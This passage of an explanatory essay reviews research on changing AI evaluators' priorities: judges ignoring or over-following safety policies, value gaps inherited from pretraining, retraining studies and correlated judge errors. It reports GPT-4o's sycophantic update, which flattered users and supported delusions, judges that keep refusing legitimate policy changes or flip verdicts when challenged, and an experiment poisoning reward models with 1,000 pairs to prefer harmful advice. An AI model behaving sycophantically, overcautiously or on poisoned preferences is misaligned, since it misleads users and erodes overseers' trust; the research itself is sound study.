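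A test with an absurd policy supports this explanation. Alloula and colleagues told the judges that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges classified texts about sports, where they had no strong habit to overcome, with over 95% accuracy. Most also followed the policy on the original requests, which all counted as safe under it, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15–45% of them.

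That may not be a defect, because anyone who can edit the prompt of a fully obedient safety judge can make it approve anything. Developers may have trained some judges to resist such edits. But a judge that resists malicious edits may also resist legitimate ones, such as a hospital's edit to allow explicit discussion of overdoses.

The relabelling result is less tidy when we look at accuracy. These figures are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

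| Definition | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention of the five topics unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Relabelling restored accuracy under the definition that treated self-harm and sexual content differently, but barely helped under the strict one. When the judges assessed a chatbot's answer along with the request, relabelling lowered accuracy under the strict definition from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing. The judges changed more verdicts, but often ones they should have left alone. The prompt with numbered categories also spelled out both outcomes for each topic, whereas the original had the judge think in terms of severity, so some of the improvement may come from a plainer layout.

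Even so, the experiment reveals a weakness in the usual way of checking a judge, which is to compare its verdicts with those of annotators. Without a safety definition, the judges' accuracy was within about two percentage points of their accuracy with the standard one. A company could write a detailed policy, find that the judge agrees with its annotators, and conclude that the judge follows the policy, when it would have given nearly the same verdicts without it. The company would learn more by testing requests where the policy requires a different verdict from the one the judge gives without it.

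Judges also differed in how much they responded to new definitions. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most responsive, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Responsiveness wasn't reliably related to accuracy, so a leaderboard based on agreement with humans wouldn't identify the more responsive judges. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and later models may do better.

### Steering reward models towards a group

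A developer can also put instructions in front of the text that a reward model scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether this could make seven open reward models reflect the views of a particular social group. The questions came from American opinion surveys. For each one, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer, converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and compared them with the group's actual answers. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the match is

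$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q),\, D_G(q)\big)}{N - 1}\right)$$

Q is the set of questions, D_M and D_G are the model's and the group's shares, and N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much opinion must move, and how far, to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose the options are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the model puts everything on "agree", and the group splits evenly between "agree" and "neutral". Half of the opinion must move one step, so W is 0.5 and the match is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

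Elle tried to steer models toward a target group with three kinds of prompt: a short self-description by a member of the group, an instruction to answer as a member, and a survey question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in. The effect sizes were small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively), and most models matched the target group better without any steering. On a separate test of stereotypes, the prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

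These results show that such prompts didn't work on older reward models. Most of the seven models date from 2023, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The models were trained to score responses to a user's request, and that training probably didn't teach them to use a description of a person as a guide to whose values should count.

Newer reward models can learn that skill directly. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes one that learns to rank responses by a principle supplied with them in plain language, with the aim of handling principles it hasn't seen before. Tests of this ability have so far tended not to cover values. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, 487 examples that test whether reward models can apply principles such as avoiding repetition or including key information. A reward model could do very well on it and still fail to follow an instruction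 to put frankness before caution.

### Too rigid and too pliable

Alloula and colleagues' judges look too rigid, but judges in other experiments look too easily swayed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges and found that they reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a safety policy as to changes in what it required. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, but a much larger one showed the same pattern.

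Suppose a new policy should change 15 of an AI judge's 100 verdicts but changes only five, and rewording the old policy without changing its meaning would also have changed five. The judge is too rigid, because it missed at least ten of the changes, and it is also too sensitive to wording. A developer who saw five verdicts change after editing the policy couldn't tell whether the judge had responded to the new rule or just to the new wording.

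The evidence on wording is mixed, though. Alloula and colleagues found that three rewordings of their prompt hardly affected most judges' accuracy. Many verdicts may still have changed, since accuracy stays the same if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) counted individual verdicts. After the prompt was reformatted, one large judge gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations. Other judges agreed with it on only 77–90%, so replacing the judge would usually have changed more verdicts than reformatting the prompt.

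In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), judges rarely changed their verdicts when asked again in neutral terms, but could reverse them when someone challenged the verdict in conversation. Their stated confidence didn't show which verdicts were vulnerable. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits to a judge's written criteria can pass the usual validation and still shift its preferences.

So judges are both too rigid and too pliable, and neither fault makes up for the other. A lasting change of priority requires a judge that follows the meaning of an instruction and isn't affected by its wording. A judge fails on both counts if it keeps using its old definition of "unsafe" but changes its verdict after a rewrite or an objection.

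This doesn't prove that value priorities are harder to change by instruction than surface biases. Prompting also failed to remove length bias in every judge that Soumik tested. The clearest examples of rigid priorities concern safety, where developers have trained their models heavily. A judge may have much weaker tendencies about how frankly to discuss a prognosis. If so, a sentence in the prompt might work as well as the rule about ball sports did.

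## Changing priorities by retraining

Most reward models don't take instructions, so a developer who wants to change a model's priorities usually has to train it further. The main evidence that this is difficult comes from Christian and colleagues, who traced value differences between reward models back to the underlying language models and found that some survived a good deal of later training. But their result supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because nobody had chosen the training data to change those values.

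### Scoring every word

The "Love" and "Freedom" comparison uses exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Researchers therefore can't miss a high-scoring answer just because they didn't think to test it. The method only suits very short answers, because the number of possible replies multiplies with every extra token.

Christian and colleagues expanded the original question into 54 versions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. They gave these to ten reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. To limit computation, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse texts. One lists agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("friends", "love").

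On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This is reassuring because a model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would not have shown a reversal.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. If both groups followed a bell curve, a value drawn from the higher group would be higher than one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap heavily. The ten models also came from only five developers, so they are fewer than ten independent cases.

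The other dictionary covers five moral themes. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the evidence on the other four themes is weaker.

### Tracing the gap to pretraining

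A reward model usually starts as a language model that has been pretrained on a vast body of text and then trained to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues looked for the same gap at these earlier stages. An ordinary language model gives each possible next token a probability instead of scoring replies. The instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differed in the same way as the reward models on 82 nouns that both vocabularies contain. So did the versions that had only been pretrained.

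The researchers also turned the difference between two language models into a kind of reward. In theory, reinforcement learning multiplies a model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities shows what reward would turn one model into the other. The raw ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

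$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for token y and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6, the score is 0.35 × ln 6, or about 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000003. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and all ten received the highest scores.

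They then compared Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion on the "greatest thing ever" question. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations. The gap generally grew with model size, so a developer can't count on a larger base model to remove it.

### Training on general preference data

To see whether preference training would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used identical data and settings for both and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. They trained on Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

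With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few saved copies, and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but never closed. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages".

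The choice of dataset had little effect, but offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and Llama remained even with the largest sample.

Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap in reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That training included a regularizer, an extra term that preserves the model's ability to write text. The regularizer may also have preserved the base model's values, so these models don't show what standard training on that many pairs would do.

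The experiments have other limits. The researchers trained only small models and tracked the gap during training with a single question. They also followed just one pair of values, and offsetting several differences at once might require more data.

### What the training data rewarded

Skywork and Unified Feedback are general collections of preferences. Nobody assembled them to make a reward model give more weight to families or less to freedom. Corrections for length bias, by contrast, are designed to reduce that specific bias.

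The toy reward model, with its separate weight for each quality, shows why this matters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each preference pair pushes the weight on frankness by an amount proportional to

$$\big(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)\big)\,(f_c - f_r)$$

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and f_c and f_r are their levels of frankness. If the answers are equally frank, the second factor is zero and the pair does not change the weight. Training only on such pairs, however many, would therefore leave the model's priority the same as in the base model.

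Suppose that the answers differ only by one unit of frankness, that the weight is 1, and that the labels are unrelated to frankness. In half of the pairs the chosen answer is franker, and each of those pushes the weight up by 0.27. In the other half the rejected answer is franker, and each pushes the weight down by 0.73. The weight therefore falls at first, but the net push shrinks as the weight approaches zero. This resembles the early narrowing that Christian and colleagues saw, although real reward models are far more complicated.

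If a developer instead selects pairs in which the chosen answer is always franker, every pair increases the weight on frankness. Corrections for surface bias often work this way. For example, researchers train on pairs in which the worse answer has the feature that the judge wrongly favors. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a more direct method, which finds the attributes a reward model is sensitive to, such as length or a confident tone, then edits the final layer that produces the score to reduce their influence. This raised the results of five reward models on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, respectively.

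The persistence of a value through untargeted training doesn't show that it would resist targeted training. A fair comparison would also test whether length bias survives training on 100,000 general preference pairs. It might well, since annotators often choose the longer answer. Christian and colleagues did show that a priority nobody has noticed can survive ordinary training, which makes detecting such priorities more important.

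### Ordinary data and opposed stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested both kinds of data on chatbots built on Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, five times per question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities, and a "value drift" as any change in them during training.

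The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the models on example conversations and quickly changed their stances. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of AI-written examples, instead raised supportive answers by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration.

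The next stage used preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues compared two ordinary datasets with one they built. For their dataset, an AI system answered 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a value and once against it. They trained models to prefer the supportive answers in one run and the opposing answers in another.

They also compared three training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO is similar but has no frozen copy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from where it started. These are the changes for Llama 3 3B, in percentage points. The ordinary data are from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset:

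| Method and topic | Ordinary data: supportive answers | Opposed stances, support preferred: supportive answers | Opposed stances, opposition preferred: opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, abortion | +7 | +84 | +90 |
| DPO, immigration | +2 | +53 | +46 |
| DPO, climate action | +1 | +44 | +57 |
| SimPO, abortion | +11 | +43 | 0 |
| SimPO, immigration | +18 | +15 | +2 |
| SimPO, climate action | +27 | +24 | +2 |
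| PPO, abortion | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| PPO, immigration | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| PPO, climate action | +20 | +5 | +4 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary data hardly change a model's values because the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances. They measured the stances in both ordinary datasets and found this in most pairs. The DPO results fit the explanation very well. The other results fit it badly, since a rise of 27 points is not small, and under PPO the ordinary data moved the model further than the data with opposed stances did.

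The methods also differed in ways that make them hard to compare. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 20 times higher for DPO than for SimPO or for the chatbot stage of PPO. The researchers attribute PPO's small effects to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. PPO appears to have changed models trained on Alpaca much more, but the paper reports identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong.

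The DPO results still show that preference training can change a value a great deal when the data reward the change. But such data may not be enough if other parts of the training limit the change.

### Removing a learned preference

An October 2026 study looked at what it takes to undo a preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, started with American survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans. For each of three such divisions (party, education and religion), they used half of the questions for training, in 25 wordings each, which gave 1,300 to 2,500 examples. They then varied the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They measured the resulting preference with an agreement score:

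$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally often.

Liu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or by both. GRPO has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that earn more reward. On the questions about party that the training covered, the models' scores were on average about 12 percentage points further from an even split than the training data. Part of this effect comes from counting only a model's most probable answer, but a weaker effect remained when they used the full probabilities. On questions the training had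 not covered, the models shifted in the same direction but less.

To test whether retraining could remove a preference, they made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each further on different mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring all 11 to equal agreement, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO preserved more of the old preference. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach equal agreement.

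When the researchers applied DPO and then GRPO, and corrected the mixture only in the GRPO stage, no mixture produced equal agreement in four of the 11 Llama models, five of the 11 Qwen models and eight of the 11 OLMo models. GRPO can only reinforce answers that a model produces, so it cannot reinforce the Democratic answer in a model that always gives the Republican one.

Even a successful correction may not last. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned towards one party and fine-tuned them on the other party's answers. The fine-tuning changed 20–28% of the relevant answers on average in models whose earlier training had consistently favoured the same party, but 35–83% in models where a later training stage had reversed an earlier preference. If evaluators behave similarly, a corrected priority may be easier to undo than one that was there from the start.

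Preferences also spread through data that contained no opinions. The researchers had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those of the models they were trained on. A developer could therefore correct one model and then reintroduce the old preference through training data from another.

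Performance on eight tests of general ability did not vary systematically with the mixture of opinions, although further training itself sometimes affected it.

### From answering to judging

Both studies concern models that generate answers, not evaluators. Their results apply to evaluators only if an evaluator learns from targeted data in a similar way and its learned preference affects how it scores other systems' answers.

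For reward models, the mathematics gives some reason for optimism. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but in place of a reward model's score it uses

$$\beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_old is the probability that the frozen copy gives to the same answer, and β is a constant. The two models are identical at the start, so this quantity is zero for every answer, and the formula predicts an even split however partisan the model is. Balanced data already match that prediction, so training on them doesn't push the model to change, which would explain why its old preferences remained.

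A standard reward model has no frozen copy in its formula. If it scores cautious answers 2 points above frank ones, it predicts that people will choose the cautious answer 88% of the time. Balanced data contradict this prediction, so training on them pulls the gap towards zero. Reward models can also learn from answers they didn't produce, so they avoid GRPO's difficulty.

The link between opinions and verdicts is less certain for AI judges. A model that has learned to support a policy in its own answers might still grade an essay against the policy fairly, as a teacher can. A model that gives neutral answers might also mark down essays on one side. Neither study tested these possibilities. Both measured which side a model takes on a topic, not how much caution it will trade for frankness.

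### A thousand targeted pairs

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test on evaluators. To study how easily someone could corrupt a reward model, Puri and Prakash trained two strong open reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B, to prefer plausible but harmful advice to sound advice. Each training set had 1,000 pairs, either all medical or all financial. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields.

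Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful advice. It preferred that advice in 87.6% of pairs after medical training and 97.6% after financial training. The reward models' developers had originally trained them on 26 million preference pairs, so a very small amount of targeted data reversed a priority that had either come from that earlier training or survived it.

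Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. These are the shares of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful advice after the medical training:

| Base model | Language model, before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

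The comparison is rough because the researchers had to infer a language model's preference from the probability it assigned to each answer. But it suggests that reward models are at least as easy to change as language models. If so, the DPO results in *Value Drifts* may understate how much targeted data can change an evaluator.

The medical training had noticeable side effects. The Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8% to 78.5%, its score for following precise instructions fell by 11.9 points, and its safety score fell by 11.0. The new preference also spread well beyond medicine, and the model now favoured harmful advice in 55% of pairs about relationships and in every pair about safety at home.

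A control experiment is more relevant to ordinary value priorities. Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. This copy then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22.2% of the medical ones, compared with none before. The politer answers also tended to be vaguer, and the researchers suggest the model may have learned to favour reassurance, which the harmful answers offered too. A developer who wanted gentler prognoses could easily make the same mistake.

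These results weaken premise 3 as a claim about engineering. So do the reward models that researchers adjusted through explicit weights and the AI judges they reweighted with 256 labels per dataset. But Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot on the altered reward models, and hardly anyone disputes the preference they changed. A priority that 1,000 pairs can correct may also be just as easy for the next round of training to undo.

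No published study appears to have retrained an evaluator to change a contested priority, such as how it weighs caution against frankness, and then checked what else changed. Such a study would need to include tests for side effects, like bluntness towards bereaved people, and a retest after more training on ordinary data. If 1,000 pairs are enough, the cost of labelling them is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

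## Who notices, who decides and what a change costs

Even if 1,000 labelled pairs can change a reward model's priority, nobody will collect them until somebody notices the priority and someone with authority over the model decides to change it. In the meantime, other systems may come to depend on the model, which would make it harder to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody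 could foresee the air pollution.

A new AI judge is in a similar position. Its developer can replace it in an afternoon, because nothing depends on its verdicts yet. But nobody knows yet how its preference for caution will affect the patients who talk to chatbots trained on those verdicts. By the time patients or doctors notice the effects, the developer may have millions of stored labels, several chatbots trained on them, and a leaderboard whose old scores wouldn't be comparable with a new judge's.

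Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. For evaluators, computing is often a small part of the control cost. Soumik's combined strategy cost a tenth of a cent per comparison. At that rate, rescoring 200 chatbots on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would cost about $160. Retraining the chatbots and dealing with users who liked them as they were would cost far more.

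*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience has refuted the bleakest version of the dilemma. People did clean up cars, although they started only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Control has worked best when a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, such as exhaust fumes, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. Position and length bias are more like exhaust fumes, whereas the harm from an overcautious prognosis depends on what the patient does next, such as whether he puts off a last trip to see his family.

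### Who loses from a correction

When AlpacaEval corrected its scores for length bias, some chatbots fell in the ranking, and their developers had reason to mind. But to object, they would have had to argue that a chatbot deserves a higher rank just for writing more.

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 cancer patients want to know their odds and 400 would rather not. If the developer changes the evaluator to favour frankness over caution, the 600 get answers they like more and the 400 get answers they like less. The change may be right on balance, but it leaves the 400 worse off by their own standards. They can reasonably object, because not wanting to know one's odds isn't a mistake.

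The people who would gain may also be less likely to press for the change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable parties, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. A cautious evaluator may immediately spare its owner complaints and lawsuits. The patients who would have preferred a franker answer are scattered, and most will never see one.

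Letting each patient choose would remove some of the conflict. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using its chatbot each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". But somebody still has to set the default, and a user's choice doesn't settle cases where the answer affects someone else. It also isn't obvious who should have a say. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide which people a technology affects, and they think later work on responsible innovation still struggles with this question.

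### The GPT-4o reversal

In April 2025 OpenAI undid an unwanted priority within days. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, and the weights on those signals affect how the chatbots behave. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

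OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

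OpenAI could easily undo the update because it still had the old version and could switch ChatGPT's users back to it. The company also didn't need a new agreement about what behavior to aim for, because its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

This is good evidence for the optimist, since OpenAI reversed a priority that had scored well on its own metrics. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. But the chatbot's behaviour had changed within days, so users had something to compare it with. If it had been as flattering from the start, fewer of them might have noticed, and OpenAI would have had no better version to restore. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time without adding a test for it to the release process.

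The trial also shows that whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the reference standard. If the company had relied only on what trial users liked, it would have judged the sycophantic version to be better.

### New policies and old verdicts

Companies also revise the documents that state their models' values. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution it uses to train Claude. According to the company's post *Claude's new constitution*, the old version was a list of standalone principles, and the new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways.

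Revising a policy doesn't guarantee that verdicts will change, though. GPT-4o became sycophantic under a policy that discouraged sycophancy, and the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often kept to their own definitions of "safe" when the instructions gave a different one. Overall scores can hide this. If the old and new policies disagree on only 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 pairs, an evaluator that still follows the old one perfectly will score 95% against the new one.

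### Replacement and inheritance

Companies replace their models often, which gives them many chances to change a priority. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training. Developers of specialised judges have another reason to keep retraining them, because old judges do worse on new models' answers.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with difficult mathematics problems. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than the old judges. On the older answers, they were at most 3.3 points less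 accurate than the old judges, and sometimes more accurate.

These results concern correct answers, not values, but the training method matters for both. Singh and colleagues followed the common practice of having a teacher model write explanations and verdicts for the new judges to learn from. They then used the answer key to separate the teacher's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. There is no answer key for frank and cautious prognoses, so a developer who used the same method could pass the teacher's priority on to the new judge.

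Several experiments suggest that preferences pass between models this way. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, smaller models picked up opinions from answers that didn't express any. Models built on Llama wrote all of those answers, but models built on Qwen and OLMo picked up the opinions too. A developer therefore can't rely on a different base model to block the transfer, and the new base may bring value differences from its own pretraining, as Christian and colleagues found.

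Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the copies. They measured how far each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers. If each judge gave its own copy a win rate of 60% and the other judge gave that copy 40%, each judge's rate for its own copy would be 20% above the two judges' average of 50%, and the leakage score would be 20%.

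| What the copy learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Answers from another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The preference barely weakened in the second generation. It was much weaker when the copies learned from the judge's choices, as a reward model does, instead of from its answers. A new reward model may therefore inherit less from an old judge's labels than a chatbot inherits from an old chatbot's answers.

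The leakage score isn't a direct measure of value priorities either. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of what the judges liked was probably a familiar way of writing. But leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones. The judges could not reliably recognise the models trained on their own answers, so asking them about the connection wouldn't help.

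None of these studies traced a single priority, such as the weight given to caution, from an old evaluator through its labels into a new one. The evidence makes it plausible that a new evaluator inherits priorities this way, but it doesn't show how much of a priority would remain after several replacements.

### A second opinion from another judge

A developer who suspects that a judge has inherited a bad priority might compare its verdicts with those of judges from other companies. This helps only to the extent that the other judges have different faults.

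In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As judges, the models overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

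Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out what such overlap does to a panel of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ̄ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

With no correlation, ten judges count as ten. With a correlation of 1 they count as one, since they all make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' main panel consisted of five open models, each with two kinds of prompt. Its average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as about 3.5. The researchers also compared panels on smaller samples from RewardBench 2 and from a set of preference data about safety:

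| Panel | Number of judges | Independent equivalent, RewardBench 2 | Independent equivalent, safety | Average accuracy, safety | Accuracy of majority vote, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 10 | 3.75 | 2.95 | 63% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 11 | 3.83 | 3.11 | 67% | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from three companies, but together they counted as fewer than one and a half independent judges. On the safety data, their majority vote was less accurate than the average judge among them. Adding weaker open models gave the best majority vote on safety, because their errors overlapped less with those of the leading models. The cause of the overlap is unclear. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open models further with reinforcement learning, the models' errors became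 slightly less correlated, so that kind of training doesn't seem to explain it.

On safety, an "error" is a departure from the dataset's labels, so some of these shared errors may reflect shared priorities. Cao and colleagues found large differences in how 21 judges weighted the same qualities, so a developer using a panel would often see that a priority is disputed. But if all the judges favoured the cautious prognosis, the developer would learn little about whether patients should receive it.

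### When people's views move too

The developer could ask people instead, but their views may have changed after years of talking to chatbots that the evaluator helped to train. Collingridge described a similar loop in energy policy, the hedging circle. Planners forecast growing demand for electricity, so they build more power stations. Consumers get used to the larger supply, and the forecast comes true.

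Qiu and colleagues' Lock-in Hypothesis is that such a loop between AI systems and their users will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and consulting the system, which learns from everyone's opinions. People treat the system's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The system then learns the resulting opinions and repeats them to everyone.

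The outcome depends on how much the system trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the system (λ₂), where 1 means as much as one's own view. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to miss the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

and certain to reach it otherwise. The left-hand side is the factor by which old opinions gain or lose weight each time they pass from the people to the system and back. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and ten round trips multiply the weight of an early error by about 6.7. New measurements can't keep up with this growth. With trust at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, and the same ten trips reduce the weight to about 12%. A very large population doesn't guarantee lock-in, because trust in each voice may fall as the group grows.

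The researchers also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with views taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views back to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the researchers told each simulated person how much to trust the authority, and introduced no new facts that could have changed anyone's mind. Real people also talk to each other and read other things.

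The evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat's 837,989 conversations for signs that users were raising a narrower range of ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, the range narrowed among messages to GPT-4 but widened among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. They then followed the heaviest users, allowing for differences between them. All six measures of diversity fell with each new version, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and both were small, at about a seventh of the residual standard deviation.

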